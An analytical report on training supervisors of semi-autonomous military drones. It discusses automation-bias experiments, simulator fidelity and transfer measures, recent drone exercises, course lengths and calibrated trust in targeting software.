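The rehearsal is based on the idea that people who meet bad recommendations in training will check the software more carefully afterwards. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, psychologists in Berlin, tested a version of this idea in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They asked 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system that mostly ran itself. When something broke, a software aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid against readings such as tank levels, but they had to click to see each one, and they also had two other small tasks to do.

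The students spent one four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. In the next, they learned to use the aid, and all of them were told that it could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

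Experience of missed alarms made a large difference the first time the aid stayed silent. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent overlooked the fault, compared with 18.2 per cent of those who had met missed alarms in training. The groups were tiny, and the percentages correspond to 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11. (The researchers excluded one student for not following instructions, and two more seem to be missing from this count.)

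By the next missed alarm, the gap had almost closed, at 22.2 and 18.2 per cent. The warned students seem to have learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. This is a strong reason for drone crews to experience their first failure in a simulator, since a first failure on a mission might kill somebody.

The results for the false diagnosis were much less hopeful. About 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught people to watch for faults the aid missed, but not to doubt its diagnoses. About a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong.

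In an earlier study by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, trainees instead experienced false diagnoses. Afterwards they checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not search more for problems when the aid reported none. The two studies suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function that failed. A drone course would therefore need to include both wrong recommendations and missed objects.

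The experiment leaves much in doubt. Students were tested on the same day they trained, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts, and NASA's trainees were forgetting things within weeks. Each student saw only one false diagnosis, at the end. The researchers did not report how often students rejected correct advice, so the extra checking may have led them to reject it more often. An aid that misses two faults in ten during training is far less reliable than a force would want its weapons to be, and trainees who see it fail that often may come to distrust the real software too much.

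The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects both experts and beginners, whether they work alone or in teams. It also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which arises when people have several tasks competing for their attention, as a supervisor with four drones always does.

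The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the first one in the test. Cutting the number of people who miss a failure from eight in ten to two in eleven would be well worth a few hours in a simulator. But a commander who then removed the second person checking the targets would be assuming that training eliminates the problem, which nobody has shown.

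### Drills or surprises

Instructors have to decide how to divide time between drilling fixed checklists and practicing varied scenarios that trainees can't predict. None of these studies compared the two directly, so the argument depends on what people have to do in each kind of practice.

Drills suit faults that have one correct response and leave little time for thought, such as a lost link. An operator who has practised switching to the backup link dozens of times can do it while watching the other drones, whereas one who has to remember each step will probably stop watching them. A checklist also lets a crew predict what its supervisor will do, which is useful when people can't talk to each other.

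Drills have a weakness because they begin after somebody has identified the fault. Jamming can freeze a drone's picture, but so can a crashed display. A supervisor who has learned to order a drone home whenever its picture freezes will sometimes rush to recall a healthy one. The Patriot crews' rote drills had the same weakness.

Varied scenarios train the step before the checklist. They are harder to grade and more expensive, because engineers have to build each situation. Doroftei and colleagues describe a tension between realistic conditions, which show how people really behave, and standard ones, which allow a fair comparison between pilots. A force could keep a few fixed scenarios for grading and vary the rest. Much of the variety can be cheap, because the same lost link becomes a different problem if it happens during a handover or to the only drone with a view of the target.

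NASA's course combined the two approaches. Trainees learned set procedures but faced the faults in random order, and they had to explain each step and the reason for it. Their explanations showed who could recite a procedure without understanding it, which a timed drill would not have shown. Asking for reasons is free, so even a unit with one laptop simulator and no engineers could do it.

A course also needs some sessions in which nothing goes wrong. If every session includes a fault, trainees will expect one, and staying alert for a fault they expect within twenty minutes is far easier than noticing one after five quiet hours.

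## How realistic must rehearsal be, and does it work?

The supervisor in the four-drone exercise works in a simulator, so mistakenly approving an attack on the wrong lorry kills nobody. The practice is useful only if it changes what the supervisor does on a real mission. Whether it does depends partly on fidelity, or how closely a simulator or exercise reproduces the features of the real task. Some features matter much more than others.

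### Looking real and demanding the same judgments

Physical fidelity is how much a simulator looks, sounds and feels like the real equipment, while functional fidelity is how far it requires the same judgments. Suppose a full-size copy of a control station has beautiful scenery, but every launcher stands in the open and the software labels each one correctly. A laptop that shows blurred recordings of half-hidden vehicles, allows ten seconds for each decision and sometimes gives the wrong label would prepare trainees better for approving attacks, even though it looks much less like the real equipment.

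A simulator should reproduce physical details when a trainee's judgment depends on them. Engine noise can help a remote pilot notice a failing engine, though not a fault in the steering. Simulator video should be as poor as the real video, because recognising launchers in sharp pictures is an easier task.

Trainees' opinions are a poor guide to which details matter. Pilots prefer simulators that move, and they fly better in them, especially in simulated turbulence. But *Objective Fidelity Evaluation in Multisensory Virtual Environments* points out that neither fact is evidence that training in a moving simulator will make them fly better in a real aircraft.

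Drone forces can often get physical fidelity cheaply. Cleveland and Goodwin (2012), in *Can UAS Training be Done Without Live Flight?*, studied four US Army drones and noted that operators enter heights, headings and waypoints at a console, with no stick or rudder. A simulator can therefore look almost identical to the control station. Reproducing the decisions operators make is harder. Physical fidelity is not as cheap for a soldier using a tablet in a trench, because the real task includes cold hands, noise and gunfire.

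### Live, virtual and constructive training

In live training, real people use real equipment, but the killing is simulated. In virtual training, real people use simulated equipment, such as a copy of the drone's control screen. In constructive training, the computer simulates both the people and the equipment, and trainees give the orders. For example, a headquarters staff might move imaginary battalions around a map.

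Forces often combine them. In a release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, an officer who runs combined exercises said an attacking force might need surveillance from one unit, refuelling from another service and support from cyber specialists. Few bases could assemble all of these for real.

| | Live | Virtual | Constructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Some, but nobody expects to die | Little | None |
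| Fatigue | Real, if the exercise lasts for days | Real only in long or late sessions | At most a setting for the simulated troops |
| Radio interference | An imitation that instructors can switch off | Easy to add, but only in forms the programmers know | Usually a rule or a percentage |
| Civilians | Role-players at a safe distance | Figures that follow a script | Symbols or numbers |
| An opponent who adapts | Good, if another unit plays the enemy freely | Good only if people play the enemy | Poor, because the enemy follows its programming |
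| The machine's own errors | Real, but rare and unplanned | Only those that someone builds in | Usually an average error rate |

Radio interference is one reason live training isn't always the most realistic kind. In *Integration of First Person View drones in simulation*, Hafeneder (2024) proposes a way to imitate it. He works for Thales, which makes simulators. A box on the training ground would signal to the instructors' computer that a simulated jammer was on. When a drone came within range, software would add noise to its video, corrupt its position data or cut its link.

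In this design, a corrupted position always comes with a warning that the drone has lost its satellite signal. That makes the exercise easier than real spoofing, in which the position can look normal. Instructors can also cancel the jamming at any time for safety. In a simulated attack, the drone's obstacle sensor stops it short of the target, and a radio signal marks anyone nearby as wounded. Because the drone has to stop, it can't make its final approach at full speed, so trainees may have more time to abort than they would in combat.

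Fear is harder to simulate. In LB.ua's *Fly, shoot, and plan battles in game mode* (2025), Ihor Pyts, a sergeant in a Ukrainian drone battalion, remembers an excellent simulator pilot who could not fly a drone through a window where a sniper was sitting, even though conditions were perfect. Pyts suspected nerves. Another pilot who flew well in the simulator got lost in combat when the picture failed, and didn't listen to anyone. These are two anecdotes about hand-flown drones, and Pyts recommends simulators for learning to fly. But both pilots could already fly, and they failed at things they had apparently never had to do in the simulator.

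Ukrainian servicemen have tried to prepare recruits for fear by showing them a virtual-reality film of a first battle. They reported that recruits who watched it before an obstacle course showed stronger emotions than those who didn't, and a "productive" level of stress, but they did not report whether the viewers made better decisions. More realism is not always better. Some soldiers with combat experience could not watch the film because it gave them flashbacks.

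Trainers can create pressure without danger. The same American officer told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that his scenarios use "rapid information flow, uncertainty, and time pressure". A drone unit could also run the four-drone exercise at the end of a night shift, which would cost no money, though the crew would lose some sleep.

Enemy methods can change faster than simulators are updated. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that an Estonian team found a device it had carefully tuned for drones obsolete within three months, because jamming and spoofing had advanced so quickly. A simulator that reproduces jamming from a few months ago may prepare operators for methods the enemy has abandoned. Instructors need recent reports from the front and someone to play an enemy who tries new tactics.

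### Measuring transfer

Transfer of training is the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another. The usual measure for simulators is the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the number of live hours saved divided by the number of simulator hours spent:

ratio = (live hours without the simulator − live hours with it) / simulator hours

Suppose trainees need 20 live hours to reach a standard without a simulator, while a similar group that first spends 10 hours in a simulator needs only 12. The ratio of live hours saved to simulator hours is 8 / 10, or 0.8, so each simulator hour replaced an average of 48 minutes of live training.

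The ratio can also be negative. *Lessons learnt and lessons missed from flight simulation* gives the example of trainees who spend 5 hours in a poor simulator, or are taught poorly in it, and then need 10 more hours in the air than they would have needed without it. Their ratio is −2.

Each additional simulator hour usually saves less live training time than the one before. If another 10 hours in the first example cut the live hours from 12 to 9, the ratio would be 0.55 for all 20 simulator hours but only 0.3 for the last 10. A force deciding whether to add those 10 hours should use the lower figure.

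Whether a ratio of 0.3 is good enough depends on cost. If a live hour costs ten times as much as a simulator hour, any ratio above 0.1 saves money. Small drones can be so cheap to fly that a simulator saves little. Cleveland and Goodwin found no benefit in reducing live flight for the Raven, a small drone whose training course was entirely live. They thought the Army could cut live flight by about 10 to 20 per cent for three larger drones.

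The ratio works badly for decisions about attacks. It relies on trainees being able to reach the standard through live practice alone, but nobody can practise approving an attack on a real launcher beside a real school bus, so there are no live hours to save. Researchers would do better to train one group in the simulator and another in the usual way, then compare their wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections on targets neither group has seen before.

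Comparing simulator training with the usual training requires many people. Suppose the usual training leaves operators approving 20 per cent of false targets, and the simulator cuts this to 10 per cent. If each person judged one false target, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if each person judged several. They would also have to run the final test in a live exercise or a better simulator, since no force would stage real attacks for an experiment. The results would therefore be stronger evidence of how well operators recognise targets than of how well they cope with fear.

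### What research on drone operators has found

No published experiment appears to compare how supervisors of armed drones perform on real missions with and without rehearsal. Existing research is mostly about flying.

*Use of Simulation for Pre-Training of Drone Pilots* (Somerville, Lynar and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. In a controlled experiment, simulator training significantly improved how precisely people could return a drone to a set point after a standard manoeuvre. This is good evidence that a simulator can help beginners to fly, but weak evidence about supervision, because a semi-autonomous drone would return to the point by itself.

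Ruiz-Medina, Sungju and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Drone Operator Motor Skills*, had ten licensed drone instructors follow a route and photograph targets inside buckets, in two simulators and in reality. Their performance followed similar trends in all three settings, so a force could use a simulator to predict how well someone will fly. Because the instructors already knew how to fly, the experiment can't show how much a beginner would learn in a simulator.

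Cleveland and Goodwin's review is the most useful for supervisors, because operators of the Army's larger drones direct an aircraft that mostly flies itself. They analysed the tasks in each course and interviewed 82 students, instructors and operators. About 94 per cent of the flight-related tasks looked suitable for simulation in principle, but the courses for the larger drones used simulators for only 40 to 60 per cent of flight training. They still recommended only a modest cut in live flying, partly because of what instructors told them about the simulators.

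Simulated emergencies were one of the main problems. Instructors found them hard to introduce, some produced the wrong signs on the display, and the correct response did not always clear the fault. The simulators also lacked the background chatter of real radio, so students were often confused when they first spoke to air traffic controllers, although they adapted quickly. Developers fixed most of these problems after the interviews.

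The recommendation is a judgment based on interviews and task lists, since nobody trained one class with less live flying and compared it with another. The review also left out both advanced skills and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which include most decisions about attacks.

Wartime evidence from Ukraine is plentiful but weak. A volunteer who trains units on Steel Beasts, a simulation of armoured warfare, told LB.ua that Ukraine lacks the resources for an analytical study. He cited the manufacturer's research on a tank crew that cut its time to find and engage a target from 15 seconds to 5. This measures only speed, which a crew can also gain by checking less. A supplier of laser training equipment claimed its training reduces losses by 30 to 50 per cent, but based this on instructors' impressions because it receives no official statistics.

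### Five current rehearsals

Armed forces are rehearsing with autonomous drones more often, and some of the exercises are large. For supervisors, the important details are which decisions people had to make and whether anyone checked those decisions.

US Navy pilots in F-35 simulators used touch-screen tablets to direct several simulated Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, while fighting simulated threats. The simulators were cockpits inside domed screens at the Joint Simulation Environment in Maryland. Fletcher, reporting for Military Times in January 2026, wrote that the pilots had successfully completed training. The Navy's own account, NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*, more modestly calls the event a tactical demonstration. The event showed that pilots could direct the drones in a simulator, but not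 that they became better at it.

The US Air Force sent two YFQ-42 and two YFQ-44 CCAs to Florida for Emerald Flag, a live exercise, at the start of December 2026, according to Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service, said in September that he wanted to know whether the radio and the button for "target" worked. He also hoped that pilots would gain "intangibles like trust in the CCA", which would be harder to measure.

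Saber Junction 2026, a US Army exercise in Germany, lasted nearly four weeks and used real soldiers as the opposing force. About a dozen Ukrainians advised the 173rd Airborne Brigade on drones and electronic warfare. The Associated Press reported that roughly half of the brigade's engagements with opposing troops began with contact by a drone. The figure shows how much the brigade used its drones, but not whether operators chose the right targets. The Army's chief technology officer cited the brigade's performance as proof that the Army was right to spread drones across its units, but proving that would require a comparison with a brigade organised differently.

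Drone Crucible 26.3, held in Florida in the autumn of 2026, focused mainly on what commanders could see. ExecutiveGov reports that the Florida National Guard combined eight video feeds with position reports in a single picture for its operations centre. A general said this enabled "faster, better-informed decisions", but gave no times or error rates. A lieutenant credited specialists assigned to each system with keeping the picture running, so a unit without them might see much less.

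Ukraine's Obriy simulator comes closest to letting crews rehearse decisions under attack. Militarnyi's *Twist Robotics Unveils Anti-Drone Version of Obriy Simulator* describes a version for shooting down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia uses. An operator and a navigator detect a target on a simulated radar, track it, decide whether to destroy it and send an interceptor drone. The simulator reproduces more than 50,000 square kilometres of real terrain near the front, and Fawkes (2025) notes in *How Drones Are Rewriting the Modern Battlespace* that units use it to rehearse missions. Knowing the terrain can help when jamming blocks the video. Pyts says an experienced pilot who knows it can fly blind for five to ten minutes to get clear.

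| Rehearsal | Failures of the drone | Jamming | Doubtful targets | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Simulation Environment | No mention | No mention | No mention | Announced as a milestone |
| Emerald Flag | Not among the stated aims | Not among the stated aims | Not among the stated aims | None yet |
| Saber Junction 2026 | No mention | Ukrainians gave advice, but no mention of jamming the brigade's drones | No mention | One figure, on how often drones made first contact |
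| Drone Crucible 26.3 | No mention | No mention | No mention | Announced, with counts of feeds and devices |
| Obriy | No mention | Yes | No mention | Individual successes that the maker reports |

Only Obriy's public description clearly includes interference, and none of the descriptions mentions a target that the supervisor should refuse. Forces may have practised more than they made public, since revealing how a drone fails would help an enemy.

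Obriy's results are also the closest to combat. According to Twist Robotics, some operators shot down real Shaheds on their first combat shift after a two-week virtual course. These successes don't show how many graduates failed, or how many would have succeeded without the simulator. More than 150 combat units use Obriy, but it is free, so its popularity is weak evidence that it works.

Better measurement looks possible. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that when the Air Force flew CCAs in a Nevada exercise in July 2026, its official testers watched under a new process that lets them collect data at such events for fielding decisions. Halldale's *Pacific Forces Rehearse Joint Combat Through Simulation* describes a tool, used by exercise teams in the Pacific, that can replay a two-hour mission in half an hour from recorded sensor tracks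 and command data. Instructors could use the same recordings to compare each target a supervisor approved with what was really there.

### Kendall's argument about trust

Frank Kendall, the US Air Force secretary under President Biden, argues that operators will come to trust CCAs through simulations and exercises. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said at a discussion (Defense News, 2026). He prefers simulators in which people sit in cockpits and fight a battle together, because they allow many more trials than live flying.

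The number of trials matters. A drone that makes a serious mistake on one mission in ten has about a 4 per cent chance of completing 30 missions without one, so 30 clean missions are only moderately reassuring. After 300 clean missions, a pilot could be about as confident that the drone fails less than once in a hundred missions as they could be after 30 that it fails less than once in ten. Few pilots could fly 300 live missions with a new drone before taking it to war, but they could fly that many in a simulator. The simulated missions are good evidence only if the simulated drone makes the mistakes the real one would make.

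Kendall also said that in simulated battles, pilots with CCAs are beating those without them and "not losing any manned fighters". That is a good reason to keep developing the drones. But the results depend on what the programmers assumed about the drones' sensors, their communication links and how reliably they follow commands, so a pilot can't use the results to judge how far to trust a real drone.

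His own experience shows how easily people can trust a system more than the evidence supports. He once flew in an AI-controlled F-16 as it twisted and looped within 1,000 feet of another fighter. After about an hour, he said he would trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons, according to KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*. The flight was good evidence that the software could manoeuvre, but much weaker evidence that it could choose a target.

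Kendall recalled that testers could also run a million simulations overnight, adjust the F-16's software and fly it again the next day. This is a very good way to improve software, but a pilot who had learned to trust one version would be flying with a different one a day later.

### Rehearsing distrust as well

One objection is that operators also need to learn when *not* to trust a drone. The Patriot crews in Iraq already trusted their computer a great deal, and more rehearsals in which it was always right would have increased that trust.

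Operators need calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the present conditions justifies. An instructor can test for this by asking trainees how sure they are that each of the software's flags is correct. About nine in ten of the flags that a trainee rates at 90 per cent should be correct. If only seven in ten are, the trainee trusts the software too much. A trainee who gives a rating of 50 per cent to flags that are nearly always correct trusts it too little.

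The Berlin experiments suggested that people learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail, so a general warning to be careful will not be enough. Drone operators need to know the software's particular weaknesses. An operator might learn that the software is dependable with vehicles on open roads, poor with vehicles under nets, and useless when the sun is low.

Kendall's position allows for this, because a "basis for trust" can include failures. But he also worries that the Air Force will use early setbacks in Red Flag, its main air combat exercise, as an excuse to "retreat" from the programme. Officers who share that worry may be tempted to keep failures out of an exercise that senior visitors are watching. They could reduce the risk by planning some failures and announcing that they are planned. Pilots would then practise dealing with a drone that goes wrong, and observers would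 know not to judge the aircraft by the planned failures.

### When the simulated drone is too good

Trainees can learn the wrong expectations from a simulator even when its scenery and controls are excellent. A simulator stores the identity of every object in the scene, and the easiest way to imitate recognition software is to let the simulated drone look up the answer. The drone will then identify a launcher correctly through smoke, at night and behind a tree. A trainee who sees this happen 500 times learns that the software's identifications are always right.

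Adding random mistakes to a simulator is of limited help, because trainees also need to learn where the real software tends to fail. Suppose the real software flags 100 vehicles and gets 10 wrong. Of the 80 vehicles in plain view, it gets 2 wrong (2.5 per cent), and of the 20 that are partly hidden, it gets 8 wrong (40 per cent). If the simulator has the same overall error rate but spreads the mistakes evenly, trainees will learn to expect 10 per cent everywhere. They will then spend too much time checking flags on vehicles in plain view and too little on those that are partly hidden.

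The same problem affects the drone's other behaviour. If the simulated drone obeys an abort command instantly, a trainee may give the command too late on a real drone that takes two seconds to receive it. If the simulated drone always flies straight home after losing its link, the trainee won't know what to do when wind and a weak battery bring a real one down in a field. *Individual differences in skill acquisition and transfer* describes a drone simulator, used by more than 80 training centres, in which instructors can set up emergencies such as bad weather in advance. Realistic mistakes by the drone's own software are harder to add than bad weather, because someone first has to find out what those mistakes are.

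A simulator can also behave worse than the real drone. Army instructors use the word "simisms" for quirks that exist only in the simulator. One instructor on the Gray Eagle, whose software changed often, said problems were so frequent that "we learned when to comment on the issue and continue". This was sensible teaching with the simulator they had, but trainees who keep hearing that strange behaviour is only the simulator may dismiss strange behaviour in a real drone.

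Developers can avoid much of this by running the drone's actual recognition software inside the simulator, on recorded video or on pictures realistic enough to cause its usual errors. They can also add each new error that units report from operations. Both methods require constant updating. Cleveland and Goodwin found that the training software built into some Army control stations was unusable for long periods because the Army had updated the drone's software before the training software. Hafeneder expects more difficulty with small drones, which have frequent software updates and can be obsolete within a few years. He counted about 25 models at one event for French manufacturers, and suggests a common interface so that simulator companies don't have to build a separate connection for each.

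A unit can't fix the simulator's software, but before a rehearsal an instructor can compare its version with the drone's to see how far behind it is, and tell trainees about any known differences. After live flights, crews can report anything the real drone did that the simulated one never does. These reports make live flight time worth protecting, even where limits on ranges and radio frequencies make it scarce.

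## What training do drone operators receive today?

Operators learn how a real drone differs from a simulated one by flying it, but courses vary widely in how much live flying they include. An American officer could spend nine months learning to operate a large drone, whereas an infantry recruit may now get ten hours of lessons on small ones. The difference is partly due to how much flying the operator does by hand, so advocates of autonomy expect it to make training much shorter.

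### Four routes

The most detailed public account of American drone courses is *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. At that time, the Air Force's drone pilots were officers. Those who specialised in drones first had five months of general flight training, including 39 hours flying a small crewed aircraft, instrument flying in a simulator, and classroom lessons on drones. They then took a four-month course on one type of drone, usually the Predator or the Reaper. Officers who were already pilots went straight to the second course. After joining a unit, both groups still had to qualify for its missions. The Air Force has since retired the Predator, so parts of this syllabus are probably out of date.

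The US Army's small-drone courses are much shorter. In February 2026 the Army announced a ten-hour introduction for infantry and armour trainees, according to DefenseScoop's *As the Pentagon goes full-tilt on small UAS, some services are trying*. Trainees start in a simulator, then use improved sights to spot drones and practise simulated strikes. The course is meant to familiarise them with drones, not qualify them to fly, but the Army considers the most promising trainees for its formal course. The U.S. Army's *Fort Leonard Wood Soldiers train to become UAS operators* describes a five-day qualification course on a small quadcopter, which took 30 soldiers and began with a day in the classroom.

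The Army also runs a three-week Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course in Alabama, which teaches soldiers to fly, build and repair drones, Task & Purpose reports. Students spend 20 to 25 hours in simulators before they move on to exercises with commercial drones, according to Raheja's *One-Day Warriors*. The extra time is needed because hitting a precise target with an armed first-person-view drone takes "a much higher level of skill and training", says Colonel Nick Ryan, who directs the Army's drone transformation, in Breaking Defense's *Training, logistics and property accountability*.

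Ukrainian first-person-view pilots may train for longer still. An analyst in a National Guard drone unit told Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, that a complete novice needs at least three months to reach even beginner level. Raheja, who has talked to Ukrainian operators, gives lower figures of up to five weeks in some cases and one to three months in others, with 20 to 200 hours of practice. The figures may differ because the analyst expects a pilot to repair a crashed drone at the front and understand its radio, which a course that teaches only flying can leave out.

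There appears to be no public syllabus for people who will direct CCAs, the drones that will fly as wingmen to crewed fighters. The US Navy's simulator event used F-35 pilots, who already knew how to fly and fight. Ground operators might not have that background, so the same course might not suit both pilots and ground operators.

| | Large US Air Force drones, 2015 | US Army small drones | Ukrainian first-person-view drones | Drone wingmen |
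|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Officers, some already pilots | Anyone from new recruits to drone specialists, depending on the course | Novices accepted, but knowledge of radio or engineering helps | Fighter pilots, in the Navy's event |
| Length | Nine months, or four for existing pilots, plus training in the unit | Ten hours, five days or three weeks | About one to three months, or more | No public figure |
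| Live hours | 39 in a small crewed aircraft, with no figure for the drone itself | No figure | 20 to 200 hours of practice, with no separate live figure | No figure |
| Simulator hours | No figure | 20 to 25 on the three-week course | No separate figure | No figure |
| Final test | No detail | No detail | No detail | No detail |
| Refresher training | Yearly requirements for each type of mission | No detail | Regular briefings on jamming and reviews of lost flights | No detail |

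The course lengths are hard to compare without more detail about the final tests. Three weeks may be plenty of time to learn to fly round obstacles but far too little to learn to recognise a camouflaged launcher. Public competitions also emphasise flying. At the Pentagon's first "Top Drone" school, operators flew first-person-view drones through a course that tested endurance and manoeuvrability, according to Defense News.

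None of these accounts gives the hours spent on flying, maintenance, the law of targeting and the supervision of automation, but the emphasis is fairly clear. Air Force trainees spent their first five months almost entirely on aviation, and attacks came later, with the missions. The three-week Army course combines flying with workshop skills, and Ukrainian pilots also learn a good deal of radio engineering. For a fighter pilot learning to direct CCAs, nearly all the new material should be supervision.

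Descriptions of the small-drone courses contain little about the law of targeting. American troops learn the general rules elsewhere, but a lecture on distinction doesn't teach an operator what to do about a half-hidden lorry with two people beside it. The descriptions also contain little about supervising automation. That is reasonable if graduates fly entirely by hand, but it would be a serious gap if the Army then gave them drones that find their own targets.

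### Can autonomy shorten the course?

Raheja thinks autonomy could reduce a course of weeks or months to one day. He expects software to take over 80 to 90 per cent of flight operations, leaving the operator to set the mission's objectives and override the drone on ethical grounds. A recruit would spend the morning in a simulator that gives instant feedback and the afternoon overseeing autonomous flights. In a crisis, an army could prepare new operators overnight.

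Even if the software does all this, the time saved depends on what else the course teaches. Suppose a three-week course has 15 working days, with nine on flying, three on repairs, and three on targets, law and emergencies. Cutting the flying by 90 per cent would leave about one day of it, so the course would still take seven days. Adding two days on how the software fails would make it nine. That would save a lot of time for an army short of operators, but the course would still be much longer than one day.

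Raheja asks whether relying on AI could make skills fade, and he wants forces to prevent errors before they adopt his plan. But his timetable leaves little time to practice handling failures. NASA's trainees spent two and a half hours on normal operation before they faced their first fault.

One demonstration somewhat supports his idea. *Guardsman learns to fly autonomous Black Hawk in less than an hour* (Fletcher, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a National Guard sergeant with no aviation background learned in under an hour to direct a Black Hawk helicopter that can carry a pilot or fly itself. From a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, the sergeant used a tablet to plan and run a supply mission 70 nautical miles away. He then had the helicopter fly circuits over the lake while soldiers on board made two parachute drops. In another exercise, it hovered while soldiers attached a 2,900-pound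 water tank.

Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) describes this as the first time a soldier, rather than a test pilot or engineer, had full control of the helicopter. Lockheed Martin owns the helicopter's manufacturer, Sikorsky, and Fletcher's report relies on the company's release. Neither account mentions practice with a lost link, a false position or people standing on the landing site.

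The demonstration is still good evidence that a beginner can give a well-designed aircraft a useful task. But it shows very little about how many beginners could do so, because a trial with one person would succeed half the time even if only half of them could manage it. The sergeant also did not have to identify a target or approve an attack. An hour's training might be enough for someone sending water to a known landing site in good weather, provided a more experienced person can take over when something goes wrong.

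### Giving a command and judging the machine

A novice can learn in minutes to tap a vehicle on a screen and send a drone towards it. Learning when to doubt the drone's software takes longer, because the novice has to see it make mistakes, and good software seldom does. If 2 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, a novice who judges 100 of them will see about two errors. Both might involve lorries carrying pipes, which would teach the novice nothing about how the software handles snow or nets.

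An instructor can speed up training in judgment by collecting 30 known errors and mixing them with correct recommendations. Trainees could go through the set in a day or two. They would also need to know how rare the errors are in normal use, or they might start rejecting good targets. However, a force has to find the errors first, which can take months of testing and operations.

It is less clear whether supervisors also need to learn to fly by hand. The engineer Mary Cummings argues that automation suits tasks that depend on basic skills and rules, while people are better at tasks that require knowledge and expertise. Duke University's *Experimental Overview* applies her framework to drone training. It notes that American military courses had changed little as drones became more automated, and that pilots still went through general flight school before learning a particular drone.

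The Duke researchers planned to recruit 36 people from the university and train them in three groups. One group would learn to fly by hand, using joysticks on a tablet. Another would learn only to supervise, by placing points on a map for the drone to visit. The third would learn both methods but supervise in the test. Participants would then send a drone through a damaged nuclear plant to read a control panel. After reading it, they would hear an explosion and find that the drone could not leave by the same route.

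The researchers expected the manual lessons to make no difference to supervisors in normal conditions but to help them after the explosion. They planned to measure how long the drone took to reach the panel and return, whether participants read the panel correctly, and whether the drone crashed. If the predictions were right, a force could shorten training without affecting routine missions, but its supervisors would do worse in emergencies.

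However, the plan's lesson outline includes modules on navigation and emergency handling for the other two groups but not for the supervision-only group. If that group did worse after the explosion, the cause could be a lack of manual skill or a lack of emergency training. The comparison would be fairer if every group learned to handle emergencies with the controls it will use. With about 12 people in each group, the experiment would also reliably detect only very large differences, so finding no difference under normal conditions would be weak evidence that manual lessons are useless.

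The overview describes the design but reports no results. The test also leaves out the harder problem of a drone that is wrong. In the nuclear plant, the building changes while the drone keeps working, so a participant could do well by reading the new layout quickly, without ever having to doubt the software.

The American services have made different choices about manual flying. At the time of GAO's audit, all Air Force drone pilots had trained in crewed aircraft. The Army gave no such training to the enlisted soldiers who operated the Gray Eagle, which resembles the Predator. These soldiers took an eight-week general course, then trained for 12 to 25 weeks on their particular drone, and also learned to operate its sensors. GAO did not compare how the two groups handled emergencies. Such a comparison would be valuable, though differences in their missions would complicate it.

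*Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (2020) gives reasons to expect autonomy to add material to a course as well as remove it. Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, training researchers for the US Navy, reviewed earlier work to find out what people need to learn when some of their teammates are machines. They group these needs under communication, trust and workload.

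When a drone turns away unexpectedly, the operator may see only a change of mode, whereas a human wingman could explain the turn over the radio. Operators have to know where the mode change appears and what it means, so Anania and colleagues want them to learn how the system works as well as which buttons to press. Training would have to continue after the first course, because what operators need to know changes each time the software becomes more capable.

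To build appropriate trust, they want operators to check the machine's responses and adjust how much they rely on it. They recommend refresher lessons on its reliability and limits. They also cite research that found an aid can make people perform worse if it is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. A force with software that unreliable should fix or remove it, since more training is unlikely to make it useful.

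Workload training would teach operators when to hand a task to the machine and when to take it back. Operators would have to maintain the flying skills needed to take over, which limits how much manual practice a force can drop. Instructors also need preparation, because an instructor who can't tell why a simulated drone turned towards a village can't give a useful debriefing to the trainee who failed to stop it. One suggestion is to have the simulator show more or less of the machine's reasoning depending on the trainee's skill.

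Anania and colleagues don't test a course or estimate how many hours these subjects would take, so their paper doesn't show whether autonomy reduces total training time. It probably does for surveillance and supply, because manual flying takes up so much of the present courses. For attacks, someone would need to test whether people trained for a day wrongly approve or reject more attacks than people trained for three weeks. Until that is tested, giving people who approve attacks only a day of training would risk other people's lives.

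### How much training did units complete?

A long course is of limited use if operators stop practising once they join a unit, and GAO's 2015 audit found that many did. The auditors held 18 focus groups with drone pilots, most of them from the Army and Air Force, sent questionnaires to commands and units, and reviewed a year of training records from seven Air Force units at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

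On average, 35 per cent of the pilots in those seven units had completed the year's required training for all seven of their missions. At least 91 per cent had completed it for surveillance. For air interdiction, which means diverting or destroying an enemy's military potential, the average was 26 per cent. Pilots could count real missions that included the right tasks towards the requirement, so the training was easiest to complete for the missions they flew every day.

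A pilot supervising an armed drone could spend hundreds of hours watching roads and compounds while losing practice at the decisions an attack requires. The general in charge of Air Combat Command wrote in December 2014 that drone units had done "virtually no continuation training" since 2007, because commanders in the field needed them constantly.

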